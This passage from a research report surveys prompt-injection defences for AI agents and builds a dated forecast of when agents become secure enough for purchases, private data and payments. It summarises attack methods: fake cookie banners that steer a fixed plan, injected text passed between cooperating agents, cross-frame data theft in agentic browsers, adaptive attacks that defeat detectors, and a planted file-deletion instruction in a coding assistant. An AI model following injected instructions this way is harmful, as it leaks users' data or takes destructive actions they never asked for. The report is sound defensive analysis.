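Other researchers have found a much larger drop in task completion with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. The test may understate CaMeL's performance, because the developers of a competing defence adapted it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. A detector called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks succeed but completed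 90% of tasks. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

Many tests of CaMeL, including those by Peters-Gill and colleagues, also leave out its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. The policies matter most for work like banking, so tests without them overstate how many high-stakes tasks CaMeL can complete with its policies on.

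Strict defences seem to reduce task success less as models improve. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. More capable models are not reliably harder to hijack, but they may still make agents secure enough for high-stakes use sooner, because they remain useful under a strict defence.

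Web pages are harder for CaMeL than AgentDojo's tasks because the planner has to write the whole program without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. The planner had to anticipate cookie banners, failed clicks and pages that were already open. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo.

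Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the desktop tasks without the defence. With it, the agent completed 62 of them within five tries but only 31 on the first, and users usually won't want to wait for more than one try. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because Claude would probably have failed some of the 109 if it had repeated them without the defence. Newer planners should also do better. Even so, the defence makes the kind of agent most similar to a web agent much less useful.

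### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit a plan without adding to it, which they call branch steering. Most plans include a step that closes cookie banners. When the researchers put a fake banner inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Policies help little here because they can detect an action like "send money to this account" but not the meaning of "click at this point on the screen".

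Using several agents together creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database and a coordinator passed the contents to another agent that sent messages. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the text as a trusted request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with separate copies. None succeeded with the researchers' new version, multi-CaMeL, which carries the labels from one agent to the next.

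CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the planner treats it as part of the user's instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar weakness, which adding CaMeL would not fix. Tallam and Miller point out that an agent can also mislead its user by repeating planted text in a summary, or leak a secret number by requesting a web page that many times.

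Some leaks come from mistakes in tracking the labels. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and never receives a secret label, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't easily make the planner write such a program. Their alternative, LLMbda, has a computer-checked proof that its labels are sound. An agent built with it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

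*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor, translates each program into a form that a verification tool can search for forbidden sequences before the program runs. One of its rules forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. That would stop a false invoice but also a real one, because the agent has to read the amount from a document that somebody else wrote. A company could keep the recipient's account in its own records and set a maximum amount for each supplier, but a thief could still overcharge up to that maximum.

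CaMeL is not yet a standard part of web agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes it among defences that developers have designed, but names no product that uses it. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, now works at AI Sequrity Company and has co-authored two of the 2026 papers on extending CaMeL.

### Keeping websites apart

Ordinary browsers have long had a defence called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's data. If someone has a bank's site and a malicious site open at once, the malicious site can't see the account. But an agent that reads both sites can copy data from one to the other.

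For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They asked each agent to summarise test pages that contained a frame from another site, as many pages do for advertisements. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read the frame. Brave, Edge and Firefox kept it from their agents, although Edge's agent read other open tabs. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

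The researchers showed that in Atlas, a malicious page could steal data from a frame inside it, and a malicious frame could steal data from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because advertisers control frames on many sites, while few sites put private data inside a frame. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had not demonstrated a full prompt injection. Simple injections also failed against Claude, Gemini and Comet. The study therefore doesn't show how often thefts would succeed. But if an injection works on any of these four agents, the same-origin policy no longer protects the user.

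The safest agents in the study were also the least useful. Firefox's agent received only the text of a page when the user clicked a button, and it could not fill in forms. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a summary updated in April 2026, they advised caution instead, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code on other sites' pages.

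Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard, described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). It labels data with the site it came from and interrupts the agent before it writes that data to a different site. On their benchmark, SOPGuard eliminated unauthorised transfers, slowed tasks by only 2–6% and did not noticeably reduce the number completed. Its overhead is much lower than CaMeL's, but it also provides less protection. It doesn't stop an agent from doing something harmful within a single site, and it allows any transfer the user approves.

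### Simpler limits

Developers and users can also restrict an agent without redesigning it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it reads untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. It recommends human supervision for an agent that needs all three.

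The table compares this rule with other simple limits, using the four factors of the expected-loss formula.

| Limit | Factor it lowers | Cost to the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Exposure to attacks, or size of loss, depending on the missing property | No unsupervised work that needs all three, such as answering email | The agent misleads its user, who then does the harm |
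| List of approved sites | Exposure to attacks | No searching or comparing across the open web | Strangers post reviews and comments on approved sites |
| Separate logged-out session | Size of loss | No tasks that need the user's accounts | The agent remembers private details from other sessions |
| Spending cap | Size of loss | No large purchases | A thief takes many small sums, or the agent raises the cap |
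| Delay before an action takes effect | Chance that nobody catches or reverses the harm | No urgent payments or last-minute bookings | Nobody checks during the delay |
| User confirmation | Chance that nobody catches or reverses the harm | Time and attention | The user approves everything |

Some of these limits are already in products. Claude for Chrome blocks sensitive sites such as banks, and Atlas has a logged-out mode. Google has described a Chrome system called Agent Origin Sets that limits an agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether an attacker could influence that decision.

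Tests with Comet show why a logged-out session needs its own memory. After the testers had visited several test pages, the agent combined details from all of them in a single answer. If sessions share memory, an attacker could put a false phone number for a bank on one page and have the agent repeat it days later.

A delay helps only with actions that somebody can undo. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes software that saves a copy of whatever an agent is about to delete or overwrite, so the user can restore it. This works for files but not for leaked data.

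The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, but an agent could also give up a property partway through. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied agents that lose their ability to send anything as soon as they read untrusted content. He gave a computer-checked proof that an attacker can then learn only what the agent's normal work would have revealed. The software has to withdraw the tools for sending no later than the first untrusted read and never return them. The proof also assumes that each injection triggers only one action and that the plan is fixed in advance. It covers leaks but not fraudulent payments. Dongol notes that an agent forbidden to do anything would pass the same test, so a proof of security needs to be accompanied by a measure of completed tasks.

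User confirmation is the most common way to let an agent keep all three properties, and its value depends on how often people refuse harmful requests. If users approve 90% of them, confirmation prevents only 10% of the loss. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss warnings and that frequent requests make them less careful. Even experts make mistakes, and Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

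The scope of the user's approval also matters. Suppose an agent asks permission to send a reply, and the approval covers any use of the email tool. Dongol shows that a hijacked model can use that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the software blocks any other email. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, but that leak is very small.

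Tallam and Miller suggest asking users for approval less often. Under their scheme, an agent can read low-risk data freely, but needs a quick confirmation to change the user's own files and stronger approval to make payments or send email. Fewer requests should leave users more attentive to the important ones, although a convincing fake invoice could still fool them.

### Can training and detection be enough?

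Willison, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, and Fokou all argue that only limits outside the model can give real assurance. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) makes the same argument for email and banking, on the grounds that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable there. Their main evidence is that attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that rewrites its attacks, knowing only whether each one succeeded. A detector called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, also held up against the rewritten ones.

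Fokou tested a defence outside the model by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. He sent 280 harmful actions directly to the software that checks them. It blocked 98.9% by default and all of them on its strictest setting. But he designed both the defence and the test. The software also uses AI to judge some of the difficult cases, so it can still fail in unpredictable ways.

Anthropic and Google rely more on several imperfect layers of defence, including model training and detectors. Anthropic's best evidence comes from its browser tests, in which auto mode stopped nearly every attack without a CaMeL-style plan. The Frontier Model Forum argues that strict limits alone may not offer the right balance between security and usefulness. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed prompt injection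 could be fixed.

*INFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence for defences inside the model. It tested versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that type commands into an operating system. Neither clearly reduced the success rate of attacks, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by about two thirds or more on three of four models. The only defence added in the experiment that measurably helped was inside the model. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. Operating-system commands can do almost anything, so a rule that lets an agent use them at all may leave little for the software to block.

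The two camps disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI doubts that training will ever fully solve prompt injection, Anthropic blocks banking sites, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone. They differ mainly on how much an agent should be allowed to do when only its model and detectors protect it. Good detectors may well be enough for reversible purchases, but they can't satisfy the rule for critical actions, which requires that no single successful injection be able to cause the harm.

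A harder problem for structural defences is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A request to pay a named supplier $300 specifies the plan, but a request to deal with the day's email leaves it open, so the software can't determine in advance which actions are legitimate. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content. They also think typical requests are vague. If they are right, structural defences will arrive first in narrow business tasks, such as paying approved suppliers, and much later in general assistants.

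### What adoption data would tell a forecaster

The most useful figure would be the share of tasks that agents perform under enforced limits. An announcement that a limit exists is weak evidence that it is widely used, since programmers had parameterised queries for years before they used them consistently. If a limit prevents 99% of losses on the tasks it covers, but covers only half of an agent's tasks, total losses fall by only about half. They fall by less if the users who switch the limit off are those who give the agent the most access.

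Developers could also report how often users turn a limit off and how many tasks fail because of it. If most users keep the limit on, that is good evidence that they can tolerate these failures, and a forecaster should expect other developers to copy the limit. If most turn it off, the forecast for that product should depend mainly on how well its model and detectors resist attacks.

The useful measure of confirmations is how often users approve harmful requests. The overall approval rate is a poor measure, because most requests are legitimate and users should approve them. A company could test its employees by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request, much as hospitals send simulated phishing emails, and recording how many approve it.

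Repeating the Washington test every year would show whether browser makers are closing the gap. In early 2026, four of the seven agents read data across sites in the same page. If that number fell to zero by 2028 while the agents could still fill in forms and make purchases, there would be reason to expect adoption to take less than the 7 to 17 years that fixes for older flaws took. A drop that happened only because developers had removed those abilities would give little evidence of when agents can safely do high-stakes work.

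Companies may provide the earliest data because they can impose limits on their staff. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. A survey could measure how many companies enforce those limits in software, and how many let agents pay new suppliers or change administrator settings without a person's approval. If many companies allowed such actions under enforced limits and reported few losses, that would be stronger evidence for an early date than another good benchmark result.

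## Combining the evidence into a dated forecast

The base rates suggest the late 2030s or the 2040s, test results have improved quickly, and few products use strong structural defences. Extending the trend in the test results is the simplest way to get a date from this evidence, but that date is almost certainly too early. On one benchmark, the attack success rate would fall to one in a million in November 2027. A better forecast has to account for the reasons this is too early.

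### Extending the trend

If the attack success rate halves at regular intervals, then

time to threshold = halving time × log₂(current rate / threshold).

Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. It published the models' system cards 57 days apart, on 28 May and 24 July 2026. The success rate fell by a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 halvings, which gives a halving time of about 43 days. Reaching one in a million would require a further 2,000-fold drop, or about 11 halvings. At the same pace, that would take 473 days from the second publication date, until 9 November 2027.

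Rounding alone makes this date uncertain by more than a year. If the unrounded rates were 0.55% and 0.15%, the halving time would be 30 days and the threshold date would be June 2027. If they were 0.45% and 0.25%, the halving time would be 67 days and the date would be August 2028.

The forecast also depends on which data points are used. On Gray Swan's updated benchmark of September 2026, Anthropic reported single-attempt rates of 0.4% for Opus 5 and 0.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Comparing those two models gives a halving time of about 20 days and a date in March 2027. But Opus 5's rate had doubled since July, mostly because the test had changed. A forecaster who plotted only that model would conclude that agents were becoming less secure.

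The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 also comes from only five successes in 7,124 attempts, which is 0.07% before rounding. If the rate kept halving every 43 days, a test of that size would produce one success on average after about 100 days, and usually none some months later. Such a test could then no longer show whether the trend was continuing, although the rate would still be far above one in a million.

### Why the date is too early

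Both points come from one developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out at most three months apart, and attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at rates of 20.8% and 20.0%, respectively. If that small difference isn't just noise, the halving time could be more than four years. The other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's own tests, where attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.

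The benchmark also replays old attacks, so a trend in its results is weak evidence of how often a stronger attacker would succeed. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07% is already below 1 in 1,000, which would meet the numerical limit for critical actions if only 1 task in 10,000 contained an attack. But the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 57% of its coding attempts on the same product, and every success came when an older model answered.

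Some of the improvement may come from steps that developers can take only once. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two tests, one where the model carried out a task and one where it only looked for injections. When a model followed an injection in the first test, it flagged the same injection in the second 74% of the time. Adding a separate check could therefore stop roughly three quarters of such hijacks. That would halve the number of hijacks twice at once, but the next two halvings would need a different idea. The check would also raise false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 21–28% of harmless pages, depending on the form in which it received them.

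Some evidence on how well people predict AI trends comes from Epoch AI, which examined 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, made about a year earlier. The median forecast was fairly close on four of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. That forecast was too low partly because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend.

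Forecasts of real-world outcomes were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that extending the usual growth of two to three times a year, even from a corrected starting figure, would have given at most about $19 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on these outcomes than on benchmarks. The data on residual risk, another real-world outcome, are even poorer.

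### Slower progress and a worse starting point

The table shows how long it would take to reach one in a million from different starting rates. The 7.9% is how often Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks made Sonnet 5 take state-changing actions. The 90.93% comes from coding attacks by Shade, a stronger attacker, on Opus 5 without safeguards.

| Starting rate | Halving every 43 days | Every 6 months | Every year |
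|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.3 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 7.9% | 1.9 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 90.93% | 2.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

The halving time matters more than the starting rate. Starting from 90.93% instead of 0.2% is 455 times worse but adds only nine halvings, which take about a year at the fastest pace. A gradual slowdown has a larger effect. If the first halving takes 43 days and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, an agent that starts at 0.2% needs almost four years instead of 16 months.

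None of these calculations covers structural defences or the possibility that progress stops or reverses.

### A forecast in six steps

The combined model below includes these possibilities. Its numbers illustrate the method. Several are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably replace.

For each tier, the event is that a publicly available agent meets the provisional limit for one named job and continues to meet it for a year. The date is the start of that year. The jobs are:

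- **Purchases:** buying refundable goods by card, with a spending cap that the agent cannot change.
- **Private data:** reading one inbox and sending replies only to existing contacts.
- **Critical actions:** paying invoices from new suppliers without a person approving each payment.

**1. The forecast starts with the historical rate.** The base rate for a fix becoming the default in common tools comes from three finished cases and 68 years of waiting. This gives a rate of 4/(68 + t) per year, where t is the number of years after the end of 2026. The rate starts at about 6% a year, and the median date for the fix becoming the default is in 2039.

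**2. Update on the red-team tests.** Suppose there is a one-third chance that developers are progressing at twice the historical rate and a two-thirds chance that they are progressing at half of it, which makes the average equal to the historical rate. Suppose also that test results like those of 2026 would appear 60% of the time if progress were fast and 20% of the time if it were slow. These results are three times as likely under fast progress, so Bayes' rule raises the odds of fast progress from 1 to 2 to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. The new average is m = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 times the historical rate.

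A ratio of three is modest because defenses often do well against old attacks even when progress is slow, as years of work on adversarial images showed. For critical actions, m stays at 1 because making the model more resistant cannot satisfy the rule that no single successful injection may cause the harm.

**3. Add a route through structural defences and narrow permissions.** Counting limits outside the model as the fix reduced the years of waiting from 68 to 38, which raised the starting rate from 4/68 to 4/38. The difference, about 0.05 a year, is the extra rate, s, for critical actions. The other two jobs get 0.10 because spending caps and contact lists suit them well, whereas paying a new supplier always involves acting on a stranger's text. Part of the historical rate already reflects such fixes, so s should be smaller than a forecaster would choose without step 1.

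**4. Discount for stronger attackers and wider permissions.** Adding phishing, Office macros and adversarial images to the past cases lowered the starting rate from 4/68 to 5/138, which multiplies it by about 0.6. Those problems lasted because attackers persisted and customers were reluctant to lose features, so 0.6 is a reasonable discount, d, for private data and critical actions. The discount for capped purchases is 0.8 because they offer less to steal.

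**5. Allow for reversals.** An agent that meets a limit can stop meeting it within the year because of a new model, a new feature or a newly published attack. For example, VentureBeat reported results in which Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in coding tests than the older Opus 4.6. The assumed chance of reversal, L, is 30% for private data and 20% for the other two jobs. After a reversal, the wait starts again.

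**6. Adding the chances of "already" and "never".** For purchases, if 10% of attacks succeed, half of those are reversed, and each of the rest takes five times the average purchase, losses stay below 0.03% of spending as long as fewer than about 1 in 830 tasks contain an attack. Attacks are probably that rare today, but nobody has published the figure, so the chance that an agent already meets the limit, A, is 60%.

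A is only 5% for private data, mainly because of the limit on mass leaks, and zero for critical actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

N, the chance that agents never meet the limits, is 2%, 15% and 25% for the three jobs. Meeting them doesn't require fully solving prompt injection. If agents never meet them, the more likely reasons are that developers add new permissions every time an agent becomes secure enough for its old ones, or that customers refuse the restrictions and no company keeps selling a restricted product.

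### The three forecasts

With k = d × (1 − L), the steps combine into one formula:

P(met within t years) = A + (1 − A − N) × [1 − (68 / (68 + t))^(4mk) × e^(−skt)].

| Input | Purchases | Private data | Critical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already met (A) | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Update from red-team tests (m) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Extra yearly rate from structural defences (s) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
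| Discount for attackers and permissions (d) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lost within a year (L) | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Never met (N) | 2% | 15% | 25% |

For critical actions by the end of 2036, t is 10 and k is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The historical part of the formula is (68/78)^1.92 = 0.768, and the structural part is e^(−0.24) = 0.787. Their product, 0.604, is the probability that neither route has worked by then, if the limit can be met at all. The forecast is therefore 0.75 × (1 − 0.604), or 30%.

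| Result | Purchases | Private data | Critical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 74% | 26% | 14% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 86% | 47% | 30% |
| Median | Already met | 2038 | 2049 |
| 80% interval | Already met to 2040 | 2027 to never | 2029 to never |
| 80% interval, if ever met | Already met to 2039 | 2027 to 2058 | 2029 to 2078 |

An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of outcomes. When the chance of "never" is above 10%, the interval has no final date, and excluding "never" would make the forecast look more precise than it is. The last row excludes it so that readers can compare these forecasts with others that assume success.

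The chances by 2030 and 2036 are more useful than the late dates, because a company could plan around them and somebody could check them. The late dates should not be taken literally. A median of 2049 means that the modeled chance of agents becoming secure enough within the next two decades is slightly less than even, and by then people may not use anything like today's web agents.

Meeting a limit for a year also doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet it in later years. If the agent has a 10% chance of ceasing to be secure enough in each later year, it has a 59% chance of still being secure enough after five years. A company that relies on the agent would have to keep testing it, particularly after each change of model.

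Only one developer has to succeed, but a second developer should raise the rates much less than a second independent chance would, because different developers' agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked seven models separately on 1,024 tasks and succeeded against all seven on 284 of them. That is 28% of the tasks, compared with about 12% if the models' weaknesses had been unrelated. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven, and on about 90% of the tasks where attacks succeeded against it, they also succeeded against all the others.

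### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the median and, in brackets, the chance by the end of 2036.

| Change | Purchases | Private data | Critical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Already met (86%) | 2038 (47%) | 2049 (30%) |
| Ignore the red-team tests (m = 1) | Already met (84%) | 2039 (43%) | 2049 (30%) |
| No structural route (s = 0) | Already met (75%) | 2055 (27%) | 2079 (17%) |
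| Structural route three times as fast | Already met (95%) | 2032 (69%) | 2038 (47%) |
| No discount for attackers and permissions (d = 1) | Already met (89%) | 2033 (62%) | 2040 (43%) |
| Discounted rates halved again | Already met (76%) | 2050 (30%) | 2075 (17%) |
| Chance of reversal 60% | Already met (76%) | 2047 (33%) | 2075 (17%) |
| Chance of "never" doubled | Already met (84%) | 2043 (39%) | Never (20%) |
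| Chance of "already met" halved | 2030 (76%) | 2038 (46%) | 2049 (30%) |

The forecast dates for private data and critical actions depend most on the rate at which products adopt structural defences. Tripling this rate brings the median date for critical actions forward by 11 years, and removing it delays the median by 30. Someone who expects AI to do much of the engineering could defend the faster rate. However, AI can also help attackers, and customers may not accept restrictions sooner just because software companies can build them faster.

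The red-team tests have little influence on the forecast. Even if they proved that progress was fast (m = 2), the median for private data would move only from 2038 to 2036. This is partly because the model caps m at 2, or double the historical rate. A forecaster who thinks the older flaws are a poor guide to AI should allow a larger multiplier. But the discount for attackers and permissions would still apply, and the tests measure those two factors worst.

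Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty, because several inputs may be wrong together. If attackers improve faster than expected, for example, d should be lower and the chance of reversal higher. A fuller analysis would sample all the inputs from ranges thousands of times, keeping related inputs correlated, and report the spread of the resulting dates.

### When the evidence conflicts

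The base rate and the trend disagree by about 12 years. Psychologists have long known that people give too much weight to details of the case in front of them and too little to base rates. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a correction that starts from the average of similar cases and moves towards the estimate for the particular case only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

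corrected estimate = average of past cases + r × (case estimate − average of past cases).

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and actual outcomes. The forecaster uses the base rate if r is zero and the case estimate if r is one.

The formula gives a rough check on the combined model. Counting from the end of 2026, the median wait is 12.9 years from the base rate and 0.86 years from the trend. These waits differ by a large factor, so it is better to average their logarithms. With r = 0.2, the corrected wait is 7.5 years, ending in 2034. With r = 0.5, it is 3.3 years, ending in 2030. Nobody has measured r for agent security, but Epoch AI's results suggest that it may be fairly high for benchmark scores a year ahead and lower for real-world outcomes. The two waits also end in different events, so the formula is useful only for checking whether the combined model gives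 the trend a sensible weight.

Test results also conflict with each other. Constantin's report of four successful attacks on agents appeared four days before Anthropic published the test in which Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards resisted every attack. Both can be accurate, since Anthropic's test used a fixed set of attacks while the researchers were looking for new weaknesses. Neither result should change the forecast much, because a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks would not be very surprising even if progress were slow, nor would a few successful attacks by researchers if progress were fast.

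Results from a large number of attempts do not automatically deserve more weight. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. Agents trained on more attacks also became easier to hijack, so a developer's plan to train on more attacks is not by itself a reason to expect the trend to continue.

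When sources disagree, records of actual losses should count most if they cover enough tasks and identify the cause. Tests by new attackers who can adapt to the current product come next, followed by replays of old attacks. This order applies to evidence about the model and its detectors, not about structural defences.

### The observations that would matter most

For purchases, the most useful new information would be a bank's or card company's fraud rate for payments made by agents. If it showed that attacks cost more than 0.03% of spending, A would fall to zero and the median would move from "already met" to 2033. A rate well below that limit, measured over a full year and many payments, would make it almost certain that the limit has already been met.

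Adoption figures could move the forecasts for private data and critical actions by years. Suppose a leading agent began enforcing limits on where data and money could go, and after two years most customers still had those limits switched on. That could justify tripling s, which would bring the medians forward to about 2032 for private data and 2038 for critical actions. New test results that doubled the odds of fast progress relative to slow progress would move the median for private data by only one year, from 2038 to 2037.

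A single payload that stole data from thousands of users would be the most important bad news. It would show that at least one widely used agent fails the limit on mass leaks, and would probably raise the discount for attackers and the estimated chance of reversal. How far the forecast should move would depend on the agent's defences. A theft from an agent with only a detector would mostly confirm what the adaptive tests already suggest. If the stolen data had passed through enforced limits that were working as designed, s would have to fall. With no structural route at all, the median for private data would be 2055.

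## Forecasts already made and how to write questions that can be settled

Many people have predicted what will happen with prompt injection, but few have given both a date and a probability. The exceptions are small and informal but still useful, partly because their wording shows how hard it can be to decide afterwards who was right.

### Carlini's survey and a market on one of its questions

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. Nobody can disprove "AIs can never reason", for example, but a single match could disprove the claim that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. He wrote a survey of about 30 questions. People answered half of them with the probability that something would happen, and the rest with a range they were 90% sure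 would contain the answer. He offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, bet in *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* on whether a leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) would reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table shows their odds in September 2025. The last column gives the chance that such a model appears in the year before each date, if none has appeared earlier. For January 2027, this is (51% − 22%) / (100% − 22%), or 37%.

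| Date | Chance by then | Chance in the year before, if not earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 22% | 22% |
| January 2027 | 51% | 37% |
| January 2028 | 57% | 12% |
| January 2029 | 76% | 44% |
| January 2030 | 83% | 29% |

There is no obvious reason for the yearly chance to fall from 37% to 12% and then jump to 44%. Only seven people had traded, so a few bets probably set each price and nobody made the prices consistent.

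The 22% was also too high. The model had to have been available "for a while" without researchers publishing a way to break it, and less than four months remained. That autumn, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found pervasive vulnerabilities in all of them. In December, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The right answer for January 2026 was therefore no.

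If the traders had ruled out January 2026 and changed nothing else, their probability for January 2027 would have fallen from 51% to 37%. Even 37% now looks far too high, because less than four weeks of 2026 are left and a qualifying model would already have to be available and have withstood researchers' attacks for some time. In February, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reported that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed that closed models have continued to fail too.

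The traders' 83% by January 2030 is also far above the illustrative 26% for private data by the end of 2030, even though a model that resists attacks by itself is harder to build than an agent with limits around it.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Jagielski (2025), in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, asked 22 people at a major machine-learning conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. Most worked on the security or privacy of AI systems. Some gave several answers, which he grouped as follows:

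- Twelve people expected a coding agent to write or install malicious code.
- Eleven expected an agent to leak private data, for example by forwarding a user's email to an attacker.
- Five expected attackers to influence people's opinions or purchases on a large scale, for example by planting text that makes AI systems recommend a particular coffeemaker.
- Three expected direct financial losses, through web agents or automated trading.
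- One was worried about self-driving cars, but wanted to extend the prediction to 2026.

Five people, some of whom also appear in these groups, thought that prompt injection would not be very harmful in 2025. They argued that criminals had easier methods or that users would not yet trust agents with much. Two of them made predictions specific enough to check. Yiming Zhang guessed that damage would be less than $10 million by the end of the year. Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect prompt injection in the wild would be reported by two major publications, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

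Pluto was probably right. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) says that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, and that it has not happened yet. But at least one case is hard to classify. In July 2025 a stranger slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to customers. Amazon said the instruction had not harmed any customer's resources. The instruction was part of the assistant's own software, not something it read while working, so a strict judge would not call it an indirect prompt injection. A lenient judge might, and would then have to check how many newspapers covered the incident.

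Zhang's estimate is plausible, but nobody has added up the damage. The total would also depend on whether it included the cost of investigating attacks and repairing the damage, or only stolen money. Zhang expected low damage partly because people would not give agents enough access for an attack to do much harm. If so, a total below $10 million would reflect how people used agents more than how secure the agents were.

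Jagielski also noticed that only Edoardo Debenedetti, who led the design of CaMeL, mentioned defences, which suggested that the others did not expect a complete solution in 2025. They were right, but Jagielski pointed out that a solution might not have changed their answers. The worst attack will probably hit a poorly defended system, however secure the best one is. But a company choosing an agent needs only one that is secure enough, so the poll is weak evidence about when such an agent will exist.

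### Predictions with a date but no probability

In the latest version of his prediction, Willison expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year of January 2026. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after growing used to a fault that had not yet caused an accident. Willison thinks people who give coding agents too much access are making the same mistake. In the worst case he imagines, a prompt injection worm infects people's computers and adds itself to the software packages they maintain.

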